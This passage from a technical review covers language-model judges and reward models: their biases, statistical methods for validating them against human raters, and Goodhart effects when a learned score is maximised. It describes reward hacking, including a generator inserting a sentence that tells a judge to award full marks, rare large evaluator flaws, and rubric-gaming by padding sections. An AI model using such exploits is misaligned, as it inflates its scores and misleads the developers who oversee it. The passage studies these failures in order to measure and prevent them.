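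More detailed instructions could make a judge more consistent. In *SAGE*, Wang and Zhou (2026) had language models assess 100 short stories for cultural, emotional and philosophical depth, with several rounds of reflection and an independent check. They conclude that this kind of evaluation can reach "measurement-grade reliability". Scores for the three kinds of depth correlated at 0.65 to 0.68, which they take as evidence that each captures a distinct aspect of quality. Correlations of that size would also appear if the judge formed one overall impression and varied it a little. Half of the stories were canonical works, and a model's training data may include praise for them, so high scores for these stories are weak evidence that it can recognise good writing by unfamiliar authors.

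Henry Shevlin, of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, accepts that Heilig has found a way to bypass an AI's judgement but doubts that people are very different. Shevlin expects almost any form of intelligence to have blind spots.

Some studies of readers partly support this. *Technologies of Literature*, an essay in the journal Australian Literary Studies, discusses research in which non-expert readers generally preferred AI-generated poems in the style of canonical poets. Rhein-Zeitung's *ChatGPT schreibt für viele die fesselnderen Kurzgeschichten* (2026) reports that many readers also found ChatGPT's short stories more gripping than human ones, and describes a gap between what people enjoyed and what they would like to prefer. But those poems and stories made sense, so enjoying them may not be a mistake, unlike admiring a string of unrelated words.

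Shevlin's comparison is also less relevant to training than to everyday use, because during training a generator can try millions of phrases on a fixed judge and keep whatever works, which no writer can do with a human reader. Shevlin makes a related point about processes with little human oversight, such as academic journals that use language models to review submissions, and calls them "ripe for exploitation".

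### Judges that prefer the model's version

Academic writing offers a more realistic test, because expert examples are easy to find. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed one section, such as the abstract or the conclusion, from each of a set of high-quality research papers. A language model read the rest of the paper and wrote a replacement of about the same length. A judge then compared the replacement with the original in both orders. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 served as both writers and judges.

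The judges preferred the model's section in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the writer and judge. The results were worse when GPT-5.6 wrote a rubric for each missing section, with the model's version scoring higher every time.

The early rubrics listed the claims, methods and results that a section ought to mention. A model can satisfy such a list by summarising the whole paper in every section, while human authors lost points for leaving out details that belong elsewhere. Wentworth's point about expertise applies here, since a checklist is easy to apply but doesn't measure the skill of deciding what to omit.

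Li and colleagues conclude that the judges were wrong, but they did not have independent readers compare the model's sections with the originals. They assume that a section from a carefully chosen paper is better than a model's attempt. This assumption seems plausible for a miniature paper pasted into an abstract, but everything that follows depends on it.

### Fitting rubrics to expert writing

The team's remedy was to search for rubrics under which the expert wins. The search changes only a set of written instructions:

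1. A language model reads a paper with one section missing and follows the instructions to write a rubric for that section.
2. A judge uses the rubric to score the original section and a model-written one.
3. Another model, the optimiser, sees the instructions, the average difference in score and the cases where the human section did badly. It then rewrites the instructions to increase the human's lead.
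4. After several rounds, the team keeps the instructions that worked best.

The team told the optimiser to widen the lead "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". They also limited the length of the instructions so that the optimiser had to find general principles instead of adding a rule for every failure.

Seven rounds of rubric search were enough to make the judge score human sections above the model's, reversing the earlier result. The experiment used 52 sections from 13 papers, eight for the search and five for testing. On the five test papers, the average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 for the human sections and fell from 7.6 to 2.7 for the model's. The final rubrics rewarded conciseness, careful selection and keeping to the section's purpose.

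The search was designed to put the human ahead, so the reversal is not independent evidence that the rubrics measure quality. A rubric that only detected human authorship would produce the same result, on both old and new papers. But the human lead over GPT-5.6 was 1.39 points for well-written papers, 0.95 for average ones and 0.37 for poorly written ones. This makes that explanation less likely, because there is no obvious reason for the lead to grow with the quality of the human writing if the rubrics only detect authorship.

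The team then used such rubrics as the reward for training Qwen3.5-27B, an open model. For academic papers, they alternated between training the model and fitting new rubrics to its remaining faults. They also fitted rubrics to published fiction and to Wikipedia articles that had earned a quality mark. GPT-5.6, which had not supplied the training reward, judged the results on a scale where the human text gets 10:

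| Task | Before training | After training | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sections of papers | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Continuing a story | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Sections of Wikipedia articles | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 (GPT-5.6) |

In blind comparisons, the researchers preferred the trained model's writing to the untrained model's by 16 to 2 on sections of their own papers and by 19 to 1 on stories. The training seems to have improved the writing, at least to the people who designed it. But these comparisons did not include the human originals, so they can't confirm that a score of 9.6 means the writing is almost as good as an expert's.

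Other results suggest that it may not. After the first round of training on papers, the model scored 11.0 on the rubrics it had trained on, higher than the human authors. On a second set, fitted to the faults it still had, it scored 7.0, down from 10.4 before training. It had improved on the first rubrics partly by losing qualities they didn't cover. A second round of training fixed this. But eight of the ten models in the final comparison outscored the human authors on the second set, so rubrics that exposed one model's faults did not reliably rank expert writing above that of other models.

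Training also lengthened the story model's sentences from an average of 13 words to 27, compared with 17 in the human stories, and the rubric score didn't reflect the change. When the team added a reward, computed by ordinary code, for matching human habits such as sentence length and punctuation, the average fell to about 20 words and the rubric score stayed at 8.2.

Good rubrics do not make a weak judge reliable. When Qwen3.5-27B applied the fitted rubrics to stories and Wikipedia articles, it still ranked the model's writing above the human writing. The team suspects that the judge used in training was also too weak for Wikipedia articles, which would help explain the small gain on those articles.

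### Authorship labels

Judges that prefer a model's prose may reverse that preference when told who wrote it. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) describes an attribution bias in which both people and AI systems rate a text's literary style more highly when they believe a person wrote it. Salgaro, Rebora and Rospocher examine the same question by having language models rate literary quality under different stated authorship. They note that people often find AI-generated works less authentic or moving, and that beliefs about the author strongly shape people's aesthetic judgements.

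An authorship label often makes no difference in a self-improvement loop, because the same generator wrote every candidate and an equal penalty doesn't change their ranking. The label matters when a developer compares a model's writing with human writing, because one extra point for the human text could decide the result. A generator could also learn to exploit the bias toward human authors by adding a human byline, which would raise its score without improving the writing.

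### Self-preference and shared errors

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs, or text like them, above their true quality. A judge that often picks its own work does not necessarily have this bias, since its work may be better. The bias is the excess:

self-preference = how often the judge picks its own text − how often that text is really better

Suppose a judge picks its own story over a rival's in 70 of 100 pairs. If careful human readers also pick the judge's story 70 times, the judge shows no self-preference. If they pick it only 55 times, the judge picks its own stories 15 percentage points more often than the readers do. Something other than the stories' origin could still explain this gap, for example if the judge favors long stories and also writes long ones.

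Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that language-model judges prefer their own writing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) describes how later research has complicated this finding. Wataoka and colleagues found that judges that seem to prefer their own writing in fact prefer text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. In 2025, Li and colleagues (a different Li from the one behind *Aligning Autoresearch*) found that judges also favour models related to them by training data or lineage.

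In *Aligning Autoresearch*, the judges preferred model-written sections even when a different company's model had written them. If the cause were only a bias towards a judge's own writing, a developer could use a judge from another company. If the cause is familiarity, changing the judge helps only to the extent that different writing is familiar to different models.

In a training loop, the overlap between the judge's errors and the generator's can matter more than the judge's average accuracy. Suppose 30% of a generator's stories contain a plot contradiction, and a judge accepts every sound story but misses 20% of the contradictions. Out of 100 stories, it accepts 70 sound ones and 6 flawed ones, so about 8% of the accepted stories are flawed. Suppose another judge shares the generator's weakness and misses 80% of these contradictions. It accepts 24 flawed stories, or about 26% of the stories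 it accepts, and training on them would hardly reduce the problem. The second judge could still match the first on a general benchmark if it were better at catching faults that this generator rarely makes.

Models from different companies seem to share errors. On the English scripts in WritingPreferenceBench, 13 of the 14 prompted judges agreed with the annotators less than half the time, and the average agreement was 32%. If the judges had guessed independently, a result this lopsided would occur about once in a thousand tries. Six of the judges came from ByteDance, but those from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba all fell below half too. The comparison used only 23 pairs and four English annotators, who may have had unusual taste in scripts. If their taste was typical, a majority vote among these judges would probably have repeated the errors.

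### Does training narrow a judge's taste?

Post-training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant, tends to make the model's writing more predictable. If post-training also taught the model to prefer predictable writing, judge and generator would share a fault that self-improvement could reinforce. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this on two families of open models with 7 billion parameters, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at successive stages of training. At each stage, the model wrote very short stories and judged pairs of stories written by models from the other family.

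They measured predictability by running each story through another model, which assigned a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) based on the text before it. A story's surprise score is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities. For Zephyr, the score fell from 2.105 before to 1.581 after the first stage of post-training, meaning the typical probability of the next token rose from about 12% to 21%. OLMo-2's stories became 7% to 9% less surprising.

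To measure the judges' taste, the researchers fitted this equation to each judge's choices:

probability of choosing x over y = a + b · (surprise of x − surprise of y) + c · (difference in log length)

A negative b means that the judge favours predictable stories. When OLMo-2 was asked which story was better, its b went from −0.057 before post-training to −0.069 after it. The stories in an average pair differed in surprise by 0.40, so the preference for the more predictable one grew from about 2.3 percentage points to 2.8. Zephyr's b moved slightly in the opposite direction. Larger shifts are possible because the experiment used only ten writing prompts, but the researchers put the upper limit at about 2.7 points for an average pair and 5 for the pairs that differed most in surprise.

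This makes it less likely that training a model as a writer automatically gives it a matching taste as a judge. It does not rule out self-preference, because no judge read stories from its own family. The judges were also far smaller than those in *Aligning Autoresearch*. Models wrote all the stories, so the study doesn't test how a judge compares model prose with expert human prose. The small change in b also doesn't imply different tastes, since one family's trained model largely agreed with the other's about which stories were familiar, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.80.

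Post-training did damage the judges in another way. The researchers checked whether each one preferred a story to the same words in random order. All of them passed when asked which text was "better". When asked which was "more creative", the models passed before post-training but failed at every later stage. Most of the failing judges usually picked whichever text came first, but Zephyr's first post-trained version chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. The researchers suspect that it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual". Judges can also fail to detect whether a story answers its prompt. Even when asked which story was "better", they chose the one written for the right prompt over one written for a different prompt only 50% to 70% of the time.

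The researchers also tried to build a cleaner test from pairs of stories equal in quality but different in predictability. Telling Zephyr to write something improbable had no measurable effect on predictability. Making its word choice more random did make the stories less predictable, but one then contradicted itself about whether a river was on a map. Selecting stories that were naturally less predictable also produced some with broken logic. The two researchers read eight pairs blind and preferred the more predictable story in six. By their standard, a judge with the same preference would have been right about those six pairs.

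## Measuring agreement with human judges

Researchers test whether an evaluator is valid by comparing its verdicts with people's. The result depends on which people they ask, which outputs they use and how they measure agreement, so the same evaluator can look excellent in one test and useless in another.

### How to validate an evaluator

Suppose a developer wants a language-model judge to select short stories for training. They could validate it like this:

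1. Decide whose judgement defines true quality, such as a magazine's readers or its editors.
2. Take stories like the ones the judge will score, and have several of these people rate each story independently.
3. Set some of the rated stories aside. Use only the others to train the judge or improve its instructions.
4. Run the finished judge on the stories set aside and compare its verdicts with people's. Compare the people with one another in the same way.
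5. State the uncertainty. If the judge agrees with people on 80 of 100 stories, its long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 88%. With 320 of 400, the range narrows to about 76% to 84%.

Human ratings are expensive, so developers are tempted to collect fewer of them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a test suite of 54 code directories, of which experts scored only 15. A model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39, so for most of the suite, the agreement measured is between two models. The paper describes this as a real weakness.

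The developer also has to choose between scores and comparisons. Scoring eight stories takes eight judgments, while comparing every pair takes 28. But *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* warns that scores are likely to shift more than comparisons if the developer switches to a different judge model. A fine scale can also suggest more precision than the judge has. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) cites a benchmark on which GPT-4 scored responses from 1 to 10. When checked against human scores, GPT-4's scores distinguished only three levels of quality: 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10.

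### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. Suppose two raters agree on 80% of stories, and each calls 80% of the stories good. If they handed out labels at random at those rates, both would say "good" 64% of the time and both would say "bad" 4% of the time, so they would agree on 68% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

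Kappa here is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.375. If each rater had called half the stories good, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 80% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.6. A judge that approved everything would get a kappa of zero, however high its raw agreement.

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of raters, even if some of them skipped some items:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

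Observed disagreement compares ratings of the same item, while expected disagreement compares ratings drawn at random from the whole set. For labels, any mismatch counts as 1. For numerical scores, researchers can use the squared difference, so a 4 against a 5 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16. With 100 stories, the two raters above would have an alpha of 0.378, almost the same as their kappa.

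Rank correlation compares the order of the items and ignores their scores. Suppose people rank four stories 1, 2, 3, 4 and the judge swaps the top two. Spearman's correlation, which uses the differences between ranks, is 0.8. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, which is 5/6 − 1/6, or 0.67. A judge that scores every story two points higher than people do can have a perfect rank correlation with them and still never give the same score.

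A loop that keeps the best of several outputs needs an evaluator that correctly ranks outputs for the same prompt. If some prompts lead to better stories than others, an evaluator's scores can correlate highly with human ratings across a test set of many prompts even if it can't pick the best of eight stories written for one prompt. Researchers can avoid this problem by calculating the correlation separately for each prompt and then averaging.

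### The human ceiling

When people disagree, no judge can match everyone, but one that always picks the majority's favourite can agree with people more often than they agree with one another, even if its taste is no better than theirs. If 90% of people prefer the first of two stories, this judge matches a randomly chosen person 90% of the time, while two randomly chosen people agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).

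If two people agree on a share h of choices between two options, the best possible judge matches one person at a rate between

h and (1 + √(2h − 1)) / 2

The lower figure applies when people are unanimous about some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and the higher one when they are divided to the same degree on every pair. On news summaries, the larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues agreed with labelers almost as often as they agreed with one another, which was 66.9% of the time. By this formula, a perfect judge could have scored as high as 79%, so the model may still have had room to improve.

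The ceiling varies enormously between tasks. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, measured human agreement on 20 datasets, including these:

| What people judged | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Preference between generated speech clips | 0.01 |
| Preference between generated videos | 0.04 |
| Preference between generated images | 0.12 |
| Preference between chatbot answers | 0.28 |
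| Quality of summaries | 0.60 |
| Objects in small photographs | 0.88 |

When two answers are equally common, an alpha of 0.12 means people agree about 56% of the time. The low agreement could come from real differences in taste, careless rating or pairs of images that are almost equally good. Whatever the cause, a judge has very little shared preference to match.

Low scores are hard to interpret without a ceiling for comparison. Most benchmarks for judges use answers of a few hundred tokens, but Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested judges on documents averaging about 9,250 tokens, such as research reports and scientific surveys. Without extra guidance, DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched experts on 44% of comparisons between reports in one dataset and 78% of comparisons of survey content. With a rubric, agreement rose to 57% on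 the reports and fell to 61% on survey content. On creative writing, rubrics changed most judges' accuracy by less than two points. Accuracy below 50% doesn't necessarily mean that a judge systematically disagrees with experts, because judges also have to predict ties.

These results suggest that a judge validated on short answers needs a new test before it grades long ones. But experts may also find long documents hard to judge consistently. For one dataset, the team paid about $2,260 for expert ratings of 640 documents, each about 10,000 tokens long. That is roughly $3.50 per document, so the experts may not have read them very closely.

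### Readers and experts

In a New York Times quiz, readers compared five passages by well-known writers with versions that Claude Opus 4.5 had written in its own voice. According to *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, an online essay, the human passage got between 50% and 56% of the votes for four of the five, and 35% for the fifth, which was by Carl Sagan.

The essay's author preferred the human passage every time, arguing, for example, that each sentence in the passage from Hilary Mantel's *Wolf Hall* justifies the one before it, while none of Claude's seven sentences supports another. A commenter thought the same seven sentences were deliberately layered and really good. The author's preferences show that a careful reader can disagree sharply with the majority of quick votes, but they aren't evidence about what experts prefer, because the author claims no literary training.

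A judge that matched the quiz's voters perfectly would prefer Claude's version of Sagan, and by this reader's standard it would be wrong. Agreement statistics can't settle which standard to use. A developer building a tool for casual readers might reasonably follow the votes, while a literary magazine would probably follow its editors. The percentages also don't show whether individual readers were guessing or had firm but opposite tastes. Asking the same readers again would help tell these apart, because guesses would change more often than firm preferences.

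Pooling raters from groups with different views can hide a judge's disagreement with the smaller group. Omar and colleagues simulated a large and a small group of such raters. A judge that followed the large group usually passed their test of whether it could replace a rater, while a judge that followed the small group rarely passed when the large group dominated the pool. If both groups matter, they recommend testing the judge against each one separately, which requires at least three ratings per item from each group.

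Agreement also depends on which quality people rate. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, had five people and seven language models rate 200 short Persian literary texts. On the 100 written by people, the models' average rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.40 for originality but only 0.07 for attractiveness. On the 100 written by GPT-3.5, the correlation was about the same for originality but fell from 0.34 to 0.20 for overall creativity. A developer who validated a judge on human writing would therefore have overestimated how well it assessed the creativity of a model's writing.

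### When several ratings are defensible

A rater can sometimes see a case for more than one answer. Suppose a human rater and a judge each assess whether 100 stories are suitable for children, and both rate "yes" and "no" as equally defensible for the same 30. If the human answers "no" when in doubt and the judge answers "yes", they agree on at most 70 stories, even if their assessments of all 100 are the same. Another judge could get a higher agreement score by also defaulting to "no", even if it assesses the stories less well.

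Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call such tasks indeterminate. They compared forced choice, in which a rater must pick one answer, with response sets, in which the rater selects every answer they consider reasonable. The judge models resolved doubtful cases very differently. When a judge had rated a summary as not fluent, the estimated chance that it would also select "fluent" as a reasonable answer ranged from 10% to 53% across models.

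This can lead a developer to choose the wrong judge. On the fluency task, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored highest on one common measure of agreement, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate. However, Guerdan and colleagues had no response sets from people and had to assume how human raters resolved their doubts. Their result shows how large the problem could be without establishing its usual size.

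The simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" or "tie" option and explain exactly when to use it. If that isn't possible, the developer can ask raters for every reasonable answer. In the simulations, having about 100 items rated both ways was enough to recover most of the information missing from an existing forced-choice dataset.

### Can a judge replace a human rater?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a test that gives a yes-or-no answer to whether a developer should use the judge instead of hiring another person. A percentage of agreement doesn't settle that question. The test needs at least three human raters and usually between 50 and 100 items.

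Suppose three editors have labelled 100 stories. The test leaves out one editor and checks, story by story, whether that editor or the judge agrees more closely with the other two. Say the judge does better on 20 stories, the editor does better on 25, and they tie on 55. Ties count for both, so the judge does at least as well as the editor on 75% of stories, and the editor does at least as well as the judge on 80%.

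The test then subtracts an allowance, ε, from the editor's figure because human ratings cost more. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, so the judge's 75% only has to be reliably above 60%. With 100 stories, it is (p = 0.014). With the 0.1 that they use for crowd workers, the judge would have to beat 70%, and the evidence would be too weak (p = 0.23). The test repeats this for each editor, with a stricter threshold because it makes several comparisons, and the judge passes if it wins at least half of them. A judge that passes may therefore still be worse than an expert, but by a small enough margin to accept for the lower cost.

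The results show why raw accuracy misleads. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed on a word-association task although it matched the majority's label only 39% of the time. The task had 16 labels, and two people agreed on 33% of items. GPT-4o matched the majority on 68% of chatbot comparisons from MT-Bench but failed. That dataset had only 120 comparisons, so a larger one might have changed the result. On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed with some form of prompt.

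The original test requires the same people to rate every item, which rarely happens in large datasets. Omar and colleagues removed that requirement. Their version repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three human ratings each, replaces one of the three with the judge's rating, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The judge passes if disagreement (1 − alpha) rises by less than 10% in at least 95% of the draws. For example, if the human raters' alpha is 0.38, the mixed panel's alpha must stay above about 0.32.

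They tested 18 models on their 20 datasets. When prompted to reason step by step, judges passed in 35.3% of the 201 judge-dataset combinations. Counting each judge's best prompt raised this to 47.3%, although trying several prompts also gives a judge more chances to pass by luck. No judge passed on persuasiveness with the step-by-step prompt, and replacing one person with even the best judge reduced alpha from 0.31 to 0.18.

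One dataset, the small photographs, has independent correct labels, so it can be used to check whether the test gives good results. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

Passing the test means little when people barely agree with each other. In simulations, even a judge that answered at random sometimes passed when human alpha was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. The speech, video and image preferences in the table above fall below that threshold. Passing also doesn't show whether training on the judge's scores would work, because the test uses ordinary outputs.

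### Correcting for the judge's errors

A developer often wants to know what share of a generator's outputs are good, and a judge's raw approval rate is a biased estimate. Two figures describe its errors. Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that it approves, and specificity is the share of bad outputs that it rejects. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

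true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator equals the rate at which the judge approves good outputs minus the rate at which it approves bad ones. This difference also determines whether filtering by the judge's verdicts improves quality.

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and it approves 60% of a generator's stories. The true share of good stories is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6, or 50%. The developer trains the generator on the approved stories, and the judge now approves 70%. If its error rates haven't changed, the true share has risen to 67%. But training may have taught the generator to write bad stories that this judge approves. If specificity on the new stories has fallen to 0.5, the true share is (0.7 + 0.5 − 1) / 0.4, which is still 50%, and correcting with the old error rates would show a false gain of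 17 points.

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the share of good outputs changes, provided that the judge's error rates stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that those rates can differ greatly between generators. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but appeared 12.7 points less accurate when Mistral Large was the judge. Applying one set of error rates to both models increased the error. Gemma then appeared 33 points less accurate, and the true difference was well outside the confidence interval.

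The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance, was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Training a generator also produces a different model, so the same reversal could happen in a self-improvement loop.

Fiedler recommends that researchers publish the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with confidence intervals. They should also report how many human labels they used and whether those labels covered every model compared. When the judge is poor or its error rates differ between models, researchers should make a weaker claim instead of looking for a more favourable formula. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the error rates in the estimate and can let them vary between kinds of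 output.

### Combining many machine scores with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference uses human ratings to correct the judge's average directly. A judge scores a large set of outputs, people rate a small random sample of the same set, and the estimate is

judge's average on the large set + average of (human rating − judge's rating) on the sample

Suppose the judge approves 60% of 10,000 stories. On a sample of 200 of them, it approves 61% and people approve 52%. The judge's approval rate is nine points too high on the sample, so we subtract nine points from 60% and estimate that people would approve 51% of the whole set.

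A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the judge counts:

human average on the sample + λ · (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the basic method, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts. The best λ depends on how closely those verdicts follow people's, so a poor judge gets little weight. When half the stories are good and the judge has sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, the best λ is 0.625.

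The table shows how precisely each method would estimate that 50% from 200 human labels, if the judge could score an unlimited number of stories:

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.9 points |
| Correction for sensitivity and specificity | ±8.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±6.0 points |
| PPI++ with the best λ | ±5.5 points |

The correction for sensitivity and specificity does worse than using human labels alone, because it magnifies errors in the estimates of the judge's error rates. This also happens with real judges. Lee and colleagues tested seven on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and none was accurate enough for the corrected score to beat human labels alone. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

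Prediction-powered inference avoids that problem, but the human sample has to come from the outputs the developer is measuring, so labels collected before training can't correct scores given afterwards. Even with separate human labels for each model, the estimates can be inaccurate when the judge is very poor. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

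In the worked example, PPI++ makes 200 human labels as informative as 320, so the developer needs 120 fewer labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

For example, suppose a model gets 990 of 1,000 answers right, and a judge's verdicts on them are also 99% accurate. At best, the judge catches all ten wrong answers and makes its ten mistakes by rejecting right ones. Half of its rejections are then false alarms, so people still have to check many answers to learn how often the model is wrong. The limit doesn't apply to a judge that is more accurate than the model, but a developer who uses a strong model to judge its own work may not have such a judge.

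## What happens when a learned score is maximised

Tests against human judgement measure how accurate an evaluator is on ordinary outputs. Premise 4 of the argument for self-improvement requires the evaluator to stay accurate on outputs that a generator produces because they score well. Those outputs are a biased sample, since an output can score well by being good or by being overrated. Overrated outputs are therefore more common among them than among ordinary outputs.

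### Selecting on a noisy score

Suppose that

score = quality + error

where quality and error are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. This evaluator would choose the better of two random outputs 75% of the time, which is respectable by the standards of the evaluators described so far.

The variances add, so the score has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard bell curve is 2.51 on average, so the best of 100 outputs scores about 2.51 × 1.41, or 3.5. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average each makes up half of the winning score, and the winner's expected quality is about 1.8. A perfect evaluator would have picked an output with a quality of about 2.5.

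Gao and colleagues give the general rule, which takes this form when both averages are zero:

expected quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the variance of the error rises to 3, only a quarter of the winning score reflects quality. The best of 100 outputs then gets a higher score, 5.0, but its expected quality falls to 1.25.

Errors like these make selection less efficient, but drawing more outputs still always raises the winner's expected quality, so a fall in quality must have another cause. A developer who knew the two variances could also correct the score exactly.

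### Rare, large errors

Now suppose that one output in 1,000 also triggers a flaw in the evaluator that adds 10 points regardless of quality. A test on random pairs would almost certainly miss it, because it lowers the evaluator's accuracy by only about 0.05 percentage points. Its effect on selection is much larger:

| Outputs drawn | Winner's score without the flaw | Winner's quality without the flaw | Winner's quality with the flaw |
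|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 3,000 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 1.1 |

The chance that at least one output triggers the flaw is only 10% among 100 outputs but 63% among 1,000, and an output that triggers it nearly always gets the highest score. Quality recovers at 10,000 outputs because about ten of them trigger the flaw, and the rest of the score helps to pick the best of those ten.

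That recovery depends on every flaw being the same size. If there are always rarer flaws that add more points, further selection finds the next one. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses this case, in which the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that its chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Suppose the error exceeds x once in x³ outputs. It then exceeds 10 once in 1,000 outputs, while quality exceeds 5 only once in 3.5 million. Almost every output that scores above 10 therefore does so because of error.

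Kwa and colleagues proved that if a score's error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected quality of outputs scoring above a threshold falls back to the generator's original average as the threshold rises. If the errors are independent but light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, a high enough threshold yields any expected quality the developer wants.

A KL penalty doesn't solve the problem. With the error above, a generator could produce outputs with errors over 10,000 once in every 1,000 attempts and otherwise behave as before. Its average score would rise by at least 10 points, but 99.9% of its outputs would be no better. The penalty would be small because the generator's KL divergence from the original would be only about 0.02, compared with up to 1.2 for best-of-8 sampling.

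Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on 16,000 ordinary responses roughly followed a bell curve. The team also searched for strings of text that this model would overrate, but the best one scored only 2.24, against an average of 0.33. Using it 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02, despite a large KL divergence of 13.35.

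So current reward models may not have the catastrophic kind of error. But light-tailed scores don't prove that the errors are light-tailed, and several of the theorems assume that errors are independent of quality, which real errors probably aren't. Capping the score, as many rubrics do, rules out the infinite case but not the flaw in the table, which added only 10 points and still removed most of the gain.

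A formula from researchers at Apple shows which errors matter under a KL penalty. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, proved that ideal training against a score changes true quality by

gain in quality = covariance of quality with exp(score/β) / average of exp(score/β)

The covariance is over the original generator's outputs, and β is the strength of the penalty. With a strong penalty, every output has some influence on the result. As the penalty weakens, the exponential gives nearly all the weight to the few highest-scoring outputs, so the evaluator's accuracy on the rest stops mattering. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the loss from training on the learned score instead of the true one can grow exponentially with both the size of the evaluator's errors and 1/β.

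### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart described how statistical regularities break down when policymakers use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided the law into four kinds in 2018, and Gao and colleagues applied them to reward models.

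The bell-curve example illustrates regressional Goodhart, in which the highest score is partly due to luck. For instance, an aesthetic scorer may have learned to weight a feature too heavily from a few noisy ratings. Quality still improves, but less than the score does.

In extremal Goodhart, a pattern that held in the training data fails outside it. For example, if the training answers are 50 to 300 words long and the longer ones are usually better, a reward model learns to favour length, which accurately reflects that data. Optimisation then produces 2,000-word answers, which are worse because of their extra length.

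Causal Goodhart can happen even when answers stay within the range familiar to the evaluator. If well-informed writers tend to write longer and better answers, length predicts quality, but padding a short answer adds no information. An evaluator that relies on length does well on a test set because the answers are as their writers left them, while a generator in training can change length without changing quality.

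In adversarial Goodhart, a generator tries to manipulate the evaluator, for example by inserting a sentence that tells a language-model judge to award full marks. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones. A later survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), distinguishes exploiting features of an output from exploiting the evaluator or the surrounding environment.

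### When can a score not be hacked?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues formally defined reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). A score is hackable with respect to true quality if switching from one generator under consideration to another can raise the average score while lowering average quality. Otherwise, it is unhackable.

Their main theorem is that a score is unhackable across all possible probabilistic generators only if it ranks them exactly as true quality does, or if either the score or true quality rates them all the same. A useful but imperfect score is therefore always hackable in this sense.

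Ranking individual outputs correctly is not enough, as three captions can show:

| Caption | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 |

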